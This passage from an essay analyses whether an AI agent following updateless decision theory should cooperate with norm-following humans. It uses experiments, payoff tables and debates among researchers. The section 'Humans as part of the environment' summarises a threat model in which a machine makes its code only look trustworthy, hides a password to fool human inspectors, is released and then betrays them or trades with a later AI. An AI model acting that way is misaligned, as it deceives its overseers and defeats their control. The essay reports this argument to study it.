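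Two other experiments found no penalty for being a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, placed one bot in each group of three people for ten rounds of a public goods game. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Some groups thought the bot was a person and others thought it was an AI. The label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. People mainly followed what they and the group had given in the previous round. However, they saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the AI had done or single it out.

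Conversation can also remove the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, a language model. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without conversation and in 84% if they could chat before the game began. If they could chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person. However, the most common strategy was to copy the last move of a human partner but to cooperate throughout with the AI. The AI defected so rarely that nobody can be sure how these people would have responded if it had defected more often.

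People therefore don't consistently treat a machine as part of the environment. They exploit it more readily than they would a person, but many still cooperate with it when defecting would earn them more. Unlike UDT, they also play differently when their partner is labeled a machine, even if it behaves just as a person would.

### Cues and hidden choices

A norm follower can respond only to what she perceives or infers before she chooses. She may respond to a feature of the situation, such as the wording of a sign. Bicchieri reports that posters along the Italian coast ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, while appeals in Sweden speak of "our" environment. A norm follower may also respond to her partner's reputation, how he treated her last time, or what she has heard that people usually do. In a one-shot game with simultaneous moves, she can't observe her partner's actual choice, so she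 can't respond to it.

Suppose that she cooperates with probability 0.9 if her partner has a good record and 0.2 if he has a bad one. The difference of 0.7 is more than the dependence of 1/2 that makes cooperation worthwhile, so her partner might seem to have a reason to cooperate. But that difference compares two records, and by the time he chooses he has only one of them. Here are his expected payoffs:

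| Partner's record | Chance that she cooperates if he cooperates | Chance that she cooperates if he defects | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Her dependence on his hidden choice is 0 in both rows. A good record raises his payoff by 1.4 whatever he does next, but he could have earned it only through his earlier choices.

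"Conditional" cooperation can mean responding to what others contribute or to what one expects them to contribute. The conditional cooperators whom Fischbacher and colleagues identified stated how they would respond to known contributions. In a simultaneous game, the same people have to respond to their own forecasts, and a forecast based on what most people do doesn't vary with what this particular partner is about to do.

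Her forecast could vary with his choice if she were good at reading his intentions. As a predictor, she would need to be right more than 75% of the time if she were equally accurate about cooperators and defectors. Evidence on lie detection suggests that people are rarely that accurate with strangers. Henrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which onlookers watched two people bargain face to face and guessed whether each had hidden costs. They did slightly better than chance, but only by using objective features of the bargaining. They couldn't tell liars from truth-tellers among those who said they had costs. Close friends may do better, as may people who can talk before they choose.

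A person's choice could also vary with an agent's if the two reasoned similarly enough, which is separate from her response to cues.

If the agent moves first and she sees its move, her response depends causally on its choice. In the Trust game, 75% of people returned a human partner's cooperation. A first player who trusts such people averages 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 points, compared with 30 for ending the game. But only 34% returned an AI's cooperation. An agent whose partners know it is an AI would average 0.34 × 70 = 23.8 points by trusting them, so people's readiness to exploit machines gives it a good reason to end the game instead.

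### Repeated and observed play

When the same people meet again, today's choice becomes part of the record that a norm follower responds to tomorrow. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that she uses the Grim strategy. With the usual payoffs, an agent that always cooperates expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ... = 2 / (1 − δ)

If it defects from the start, it gets 3 once and then 1 in each later round:

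3 + δ + δ² + ... = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is better if δ is greater than 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average, and the agent expects 10 points for cooperating and 7 for defecting.

An agent may not know whether it has met a conditional cooperator. Let *f* be the probability that its partner uses the Grim strategy, and suppose that everyone else always defects. The agent can open with cooperation and switch to defection if its partner defects. Against someone who always defects, it then gets nothing in the first round and 1 in each later one. Opening with cooperation is better than always defecting if

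δ > 1 / (1 + *f*)

For δ = 0.8, the expected payoffs are:

| Probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator | Open with cooperation | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Half of the Zurich students were conditional cooperators, and at that level cooperation has the higher expected payoff if δ is above 2/3. Blonski and colleagues use a criterion that gives the same threshold for these payoffs and accounts for what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, as well as the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Among their human pairs, first-round cooperation rose from 47% to 77% when the chance of another round went from below their threshold to above it. That rise is substantial but well short of the jump from no cooperation to full cooperation that the criterion predicts.

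The repeated games with GPT-5.2 also had δ = 0.8. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that about 40% of people always defected when there was no conversation. If the other 60% had all been conditional cooperators who opened with cooperation, an agent with the usual payoffs would have expected to earn 7.6 points by cooperating first and 6.2 by always defecting. With conversation, almost nobody always defected, so the case for cooperating was even stronger.

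The agent may never meet the same person twice, but others may hear how it behaved. If it exploits a norm follower, it gains one point, but it loses one with each later partner who hears of this and therefore refuses to cooperate, since both players then get 1 instead of 2. With *n* later partners who each find out with probability *o*, cooperating is better when *n* × *o* is greater than 1. For example, if there are 20 later partners and each has a 10% chance of finding out, the agent gains one point by exploiting and loses two on average.

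These calculations apply to any agent that cares enough about later rounds. A CDT agent would cooperate too, because cooperating now causes people to treat it better later. The agent doesn't need to value the norm or share a decision procedure with anyone.

By the same reasoning, an agent should defect when there is no later round. Suppose everyone knows that a game will last exactly five rounds, and the norm follower plays the Grim strategy. The agent gets 10 points by cooperating throughout and 11 by defecting only in the last round, because the norm follower's last move depends only on the first four rounds. An anonymous one-shot game also has no later rounds, so concern for the future gives the agent no reason to cooperate in it.

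## Whether UDT should cooperate with norm-following humans

In an unobserved one-shot game, a UDT agent has a reason to cooperate with a norm-following human only if it cares about her or if her choice depends on the agent's. An online essay about such games distinguishes three reasons to cooperate: kindness, correlation and reciprocity.

In the essay's thought experiment, two civilizations see each other through a wormhole for one day and will never meet again. Each picks one person to play. Cooperating gives a player a 1% chance of dying, while defecting gives the *other* player a 2% chance of dying. A player's total risk is therefore about 1% if both cooperate, 2% if both defect, 3% if she alone cooperates, and nothing if she alone defects. Subtracting these percentages from 3 gives the usual payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and 3.

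The three reasons can each be expressed as a number:

- **Kindness (*K*)** is how much the agent values a point for the other player, compared with a point for itself.
- **Correlation (*C*)** is the part of the other player's dependence that comes from the two reasoning alike.
- **Reciprocity (*R*)** is the part that comes from the other player predicting the agent's choice and acting on the prediction.

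The agent should cooperate if *K* + *C* + *R* is greater than 1/2. As before, kindness alone is enough if *K* is above 1/2.

This sum slightly overstates the case when several reasons apply together. If the other player cooperates because the agent does, she also gives up a point, and a kind agent minds that. The exact condition is

*K* + (*C* + *R*)(1 − *K*/2) > 1/2

If *K* is 1/4, the dependence *C* + *R* must exceed 2/7, which is also the threshold for the player who valued another's points at a quarter of her own. The simple sum would give a threshold of 1/4.

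### Three people who might cooperate

Someone who cooperates out of habit would do so whatever the agent's procedure returned, so *C* and *R* are both 0. A UDT agent cooperates with such a person only if *K* is above 1/2.

A norm follower who reads cues about her partner's character is harder to classify. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that people constantly reveal some real information about how they make decisions. Others form first impressions almost instantly, sometimes from a still picture, and read small facial expressions that people mostly can't control. These impressions are often wrong, and con artists exploit them. But if they let the norm follower predict her partner's choice, she resembles the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

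*R* depends on how well she predicts and how strongly she acts on her predictions. In Karpus and colleagues' experiment, people who expected cooperation cooperated at a rate 0.54 higher than the others, though expectations may explain only part of this difference. Suppose she is right about 65% of cooperators and 65% of defectors. She then expects cooperation with probability 0.65 if the agent cooperates and 0.35 if it defects, so *R* is 0.3 × 0.54, or about 0.16. With no kindness or correlation, she would have to be right more than 96% of the time for cooperating to be the agent's better choice.

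One commenter thought the essay underestimated people, who can often predict what their friends will do and can ask them how they reason. The author replied that accuracy is the wrong measure. A woman who has seen her friend cooperate for years may predict him correctly 95% of the time. But she would probably still expect him to cooperate if he secretly decided to defect today, so *R* is close to 0.

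A similar objection applies to character. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that most supposed everyday versions of Newcomb's problem no longer qualify once we account for what people already know about themselves. Someone with a warm manner usually knows she has one. If she decides to defect, her manner stays the same, so she learns nothing new from her decision about what others see.

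UDT avoids part of this objection because it compares policies without first updating on the agent's manner. But for UDT to favor cooperation, the agent's manner must still depend on its policy. A friendly upbringing could produce the same warmth in someone who always cooperates and in someone who defects only when nobody will ever find out. Defecting in such a narrow set of cases leaves few signs that other people could detect.

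The third person has thought about decision theory and might reason just as the agent does. As *notes on can you control the past* points out, two players need to share only the part of their thinking that settles this choice. If they share it with probability *m*, and her choice is otherwise independent of the agent's, then *C* equals *m*.

The table compares the three people, with illustrative values for *C* and *R*.

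| Other player | *C* | *R* | *K* must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual cooperator | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Norm follower who judges character correctly 65% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Decision theorist, 30% likely to reason as the agent does | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Decision theorist, 60% likely to reason as the agent does | 0.6 | 0 | No kindness needed |

Expertise in decision theory doesn't guarantee a high *C*. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), cites a survey in which about 30% of philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% would take one. Decision theorists were especially likely to take both. Someone following CDT defects whatever the agent does, so her dependence is 0.

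People can also notice a similarity without acting on it. When Hofstadter tried a 20-player version of the dilemma on his friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. One of them, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone was having the same thoughts as he was. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so he estimated that a third of the others would cooperate. He calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. He used his own inclination to predict the others' choices, but then treated those choices as fixed. Some cooperators had reasons unrelated to similarity, such as not wanting to appear in print as a defector.

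It is also hard to find out which theory a stranger follows. One commenter observed that past behaviour is little help, because CDT and UDT can both recommend cooperating in games that others watch. Even two people who follow the same theory may act differently if one doubts that they reason alike.

### Humans as part of the environment

The argument for treating humans as part of the environment is that they can't inspect another player's reasoning, so their choices can't depend on it. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* applies this argument to humanity facing a powerful AI. The woman who released the paperclip maximizer was in that position, and Soares thinks people in it are probably "cooperate-rocks".

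Soares grants that people would probably still release trustworthy machines more often than treacherous ones. For example, they might release 80% of the trustworthy machines and 40% of the treacherous ones because trustworthy machines tended to have simpler code. But a particular machine with complicated code couldn't improve its chances of release by planning to share. Its plans would matter only if people would have decided differently had its plans been different and everything they noticed been the same.

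If people could detect such plans, the machine would have a reason to make its code easy to understand, but an even stronger reason to make it only look trustworthy. Soares imagines a machine that hides a password in an obscure part of its mind and cooperates only with those able to find it. People who understand most of the code would miss the password and release the machine, which would then betray them. More advanced aliens would find the password, so the machine could still trade with them.

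Soares thinks this argument holds even if people ask for only one star system. The machine would have to be extremely confident that their choice hadn't tracked its plans, which would take evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses. Soares expects that a superintelligence could get this evidence, for example by studying where people looked when they examined its code. Anyone who could reliably verify a bargain could also verify the simpler property that the machine treats people well unconditionally, and so wouldn't need the bargain.

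Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, disputes the premise that humans are cooperate-rocks. Noosphere89 expects methods for finding out what an AI knows to make people's choices depend on its plans, and thinks AI is unlikely to improve too quickly for people to understand it. If these predictions are right, the premise may be false. A second, much weaker argument is that an infinite universe contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many hostile AIs, so each side gets half of everything. As a commenter pointed out, this leaves open how to divide an infinite quantity among infinitely many kinds of AI. Different weightings could give the two sides unequal bargaining power.

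One commenter on Soares's post concluded that people could get small concessions if they couldn't be manipulated and could fully understand a machine that tried to make itself clear. Those are very demanding conditions. The commenter added that the machine might get a better deal from the next AI people were going to release, by letting that AI take over in return for a share.

In the same discussion, Dai recalled an earlier position of Yudkowsky's that was more hopeful about humans. In a game with public and private rounds, where only "smart" players could work out which rounds were private, Yudkowsky had argued that smart players should cooperate even in the private ones. Otherwise, the other players would predict their policy of defecting there and stop cooperating. Dai took this to imply that humans should be able to cooperate with an advanced agent in a one-shot game.

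Yudkowsky answered that the less capable players in that example could still simulate the smart ones faithfully, which humans cannot do. Dai pointed to old comments in which Yudkowsky seemed to apply the argument to a human, Dai himself. They disagreed about what Yudkowsky had meant, but on either reading the argument needs players whose predictions follow the agent's policy. Dai thought Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about humans' ability to make such predictions.

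### Norms as stored predictions

A norm follower may not need to predict her partner herself, because her norm may already contain a prediction. A commenter on the essay about one-shot games suggested that people may have inherited a tendency to be kind because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for similar reasons. Rules of thumb learned from experience could likewise reflect an expectation that a stranger will behave as other strangers have.

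The essay's author replied that meeting kind people doesn't alone give anyone a reason to be kind, since one could exploit them instead. A fuller explanation might be that people were kind only in certain conditions, and others learned to be kind when those conditions held. The author would count this as reciprocity, because it depends on predicting when others will be kind.

Such a norm depends on a UDT agent to the extent that the people whose behaviour shaped it made decisions in the same way as the agent. Let *g* be the share who did. If that way of deciding had led to defection, the norm's implied forecast of cooperation would be lower by *g*. With *g* at 1% and the experiment's response of 0.54, *R* is about 0.005. If the agent is a new kind of decision-maker, *g* is 0. New norms would depend substantially on the agent's policy only if its copies became a large share of the strangers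 people dealt with.

Natural selection might have produced a more direct dependence. Oesterheld imagines a planet where near-copies of creatures regularly appear and play cooperation games with one another. Creatures that cooperate with those who reason as they do and defect against the rest have the most offspring. Earth is a little like this, because reproduction and upbringing produce similar people. But selection could get much the same result by making creatures cooperate with anyone who resembles them. An agent that resembled these creatures could exploit them by defecting, because their cooperation wouldn't depend on its decision.

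The essay also considers a norm follower who can tell only what type of person her partner is, such as someone who tends to overthink things. Her forecast is an average for the whole type, so one person's choice barely changes it. But people of the same type may make slightly correlated decisions. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and one person's decision to cooperate goes with a rise of one percentage point in cooperation among them all. Then 100 more people cooperate, and together they give up 100 points.

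If their partners forecast this rise accurately and respond with strength *s*, an extra 100*s* partners cooperate, earning the group 200*s* points. The gains exceed the losses if *s* is above 1/2, no matter how small the correlation is, so an agent that cares equally about everyone in the group should then cooperate. An agent that cares only about itself loses a point by cooperating and gains only 0.02*s* on average.

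The experimental figure of 0.54 is barely high enough, even for the impartial agent. The argument also assumes that forecasts about the group change exactly as much as its behaviour does, which the author considers the shakiest step. If forecasts changed only 90% as much, the effective response would be about 0.49, and cooperating would no longer be worthwhile. A norm that people learned long ago may follow present behaviour even less closely.

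### Whether being updateless strengthens the dependence

Information about other players can destroy a useful correlation, as Oesterheld shows with a game played by post. Twenty people who reason alike each send in a card marked C or D. Sending C gives each other player $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if all send C and $5 if all send D. Before posting her card, each player meets a postal worker who predicts such games almost perfectly. The worker tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will send D.

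Once she believes this, she can infer almost nothing more about their choices from her own, so she defects. The others receive similar news and mostly do the same. They would have done better if they had all cooperated whatever the postal worker told them. UDT agents who reasoned alike could do this without committing in advance, because they would choose a policy as if they had not yet heard the forecast.

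An agent that knows a lot about human psychology may seem to be in this player's position. According to the essay on one-shot games, the effective correlation is probably much larger for a UDT agent than for one that updates on what it knows.

Being updateless helps only if what the agent has learned depends on its policy. The postal worker's forecast does, because it would have been different if the players' shared procedure had returned "cooperate", but a particular woman's habit of cooperating does not. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 60% chance that people reason as it does and a 40% chance that they follow habit, and that the agent will find out which is true. Its best policy is to cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, which earns an average of 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4, compared with 2 for always cooperating. Under this prior, the agent has no reason to cooperate with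 habitual cooperators unless other people would respond to how it treated them.

A commenter on Soares's post suggested that a fully developed UDT might ignore even the agent's knowledge of which agent it is. Such an agent would choose a rule for the game without knowing whether it will be the UDT agent or the habitual cooperator. If UDT agents exploit habitual cooperators, it gets 3 in the first role and 0 in the second, an average of 1.5. If they cooperate, it gets 2 in either role, so the rule should be to cooperate.

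The commenter warned that the idea "could be crazy", and UDT doesn't clearly require it. The prior would have to leave out what the agent values as well as what it has observed. Someone objected that an agent would already know its own values by the time it could adopt such a prior, so it would have no incentive to ignore them. A passage quoted in the same discussion raises the question of how far back a person should go, whether to her beliefs a few years ago, to a time before she knew her own values, or even to ignorance of basic arithmetic. How an agent treats norm followers could depend on the answer.

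### Small correlations in a large universe

Even if the norm follower's choice doesn't depend on the agent's, choices elsewhere in the universe might. Oesterheld applies Hofstadter's idea of superrationality to distant agents and argues that small correlations can add up if there are enough such agents. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, that agent can expect 10 million more cooperators.

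Suppose similar games take place in 10 million other places, the agent's choice has a correlation of 0.001 with each of them, and the agent values a point for any distant player at 0.001 of its own. If it cooperates, it should expect 10,000 more cooperators elsewhere than if it defects. Under the usual payoffs, each cooperator gives up one point and provides the other player with two, a net gain of one. The agent values the total gain of 10,000 points as much as 10 of its own, which outweighs the one point it gives up by cooperating.

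If the agent cares only about its own score, the number of distant games makes no difference. Its opponent is only 0.001 more likely to cooperate if the agent does, which is worth an average of 0.002 points. But an agent can care about distant places without caring about the people there, so a machine that wants paperclips everywhere could also have a reason to cooperate.

Some agents' choices might be negatively correlated with the UDT agent's, so that they would be more likely to defect if it cooperated. Oesterheld thinks this would be rare, and gives a mathematical limit. If *n* agents each either cooperate or defect, coded as 1 or 0, the average covariance between two agents' choices (how much they vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)). With a billion agents, the lower limit is almost zero. But this limits only the average, so a particular agent could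 still have an unusual set of correlations.

Superrational cooperation doesn't require that the beneficiary can repay the agent. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of players who reason alike and don't know their positions. Each can give the next player $5 or keep $2. No player can repay the person behind her, but if she decides to give, she can expect that the person behind her probably did too, so she does better by giving.

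Oesterheld, however, excludes anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally. Superrational cooperators can all adopt this exclusion without any of them losing help. It would rule out people who merely follow a norm, as well as young children, animals and followers of CDT. Oesterheld still cares about them for their own sake, which is a matter of *K*.

This greatly weakens the argument for cooperating with a recognised norm follower. The agent's choice may be correlated with those of distant agents who also face norm followers, but when those agents cooperate, the norm followers they face benefit. An agent that doesn't care about those norm followers gains nothing from this. For the same reason, its choice against a rock may differ from its choice against another superrational player. Correlations could still favour cooperation if the agent couldn't distinguish the two kinds of player.

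Oesterheld also thinks superrational cooperation seldom matters between people on Earth, where there are fewer agents and people usually have ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as expecting to deal with each other again. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists later research on such cooperation in large worlds but says the topic isn't currently a research priority for the organisation.

### Similar reasoners and two versions of UDT

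Two players may reason similarly without running exactly the same procedure. Real agents can only approximate UDT, and one might test a random sample of policies while another uses rules of thumb. An online critic argues that if UDT relies on logical counterfactuals, the usual argument for cooperation fails when the procedures differ in this way.

This version of UDT treats another player's approximation as a different computation, so the agent holds that player's output fixed and defects. The agent could allow for some probability that the two computations are identical, but with the usual payoffs that probability would have to exceed 1/2 for the agent to cooperate. The critic thinks it would be far lower, because there are so many ways to approximate the same theory.

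The critic therefore prefers a version based on conditional probability, in which the agent estimates how likely each outcome is given that its procedure returns a certain policy. Suppose each player has an independent 90% chance of giving the answer that ideal UDT would give, and the agent initially thinks that answer is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect". The other player then cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the agent cooperates, and 0.18 if it defects. The dependence is the difference, 0.64, so the agent cooperates. If each player's chance were 85%, the dependence would be 0.49 and the agent would defect.

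Defenders of logical counterfactuals could reply that a prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that two agents might solve it exactly as ideal UDT would, even if they approximate on harder problems. The agents might also settle on the same natural way of approximating. But the critic argues that small differences could still make their computations distinct, and that an agent with more computing power would have to give up accuracy to match a weaker one. A commenter questioned whether computations need to be distinguished so finely. On this view, an agent's model of which computations are linked is a practical tool, and the agent can treat two similar programs as one if that improves its predictions.

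An agent that uses conditional probability has to avoid treating a mere correlation as a reason to act, as in the smoking lesion problem. Using conditional probability also doesn't make a norm follower reason like the agent. If her habits match ideal UDT's answer only half the time, whatever that answer is, her dependence on the agent is 0. If her habits match it 60% of the time and the agent matches it 90% of the time, her dependence is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

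### Facts about people and the definition of UDT

Several of these disagreements are about how people behave. An experiment could record each player's decision before her partner chose, then compare how often partners cooperated with players who had secretly cooperated and with those who had secretly defected. If the rates were 60% and 50%, the difference would be 10 percentage points. Part of that might come from the players' shared background rather than from prediction or similar reasoning, so researchers would also have to vary what partners knew about each other.

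There is some evidence that people act as if their choices were linked to others'. Oesterheld cites figures from experiments like Shafir and Tversky's, in which 37% of players cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 3% when they knew the other had defected. Another study found that people who thought their opponent was more likely to make the same choice as them were also more likely to cooperate. Still, Oesterheld suspects that most people don't have strong intuitions of this kind. Dai, quoted in *Application of functional updateless timeless decision theory to everyday life*, thinks that logical correlations between ordinary people are "probably pretty low", and that UDT therefore gives them much the same advice as standard decision theory.

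Other disagreements are about what UDT is. Researchers can't settle by experiment whether UDT should use logical counterfactuals or conditional probabilities, or how much knowledge its prior should leave out. They can agree on what happened after an agent cooperated and still disagree about what would have happened if it had defected. Dai has since written in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* about being unsure whether UDT is even on the right track.

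Whether UDT uses counterfactuals or conditional probabilities matters most when the other player reasons much as the agent does but doesn't run the same code. With an ordinary norm follower in an unobserved game, both versions of UDT defect if her choice depends on the agent's as little as the evidence suggests and the payoffs already include everything the agent cares about.
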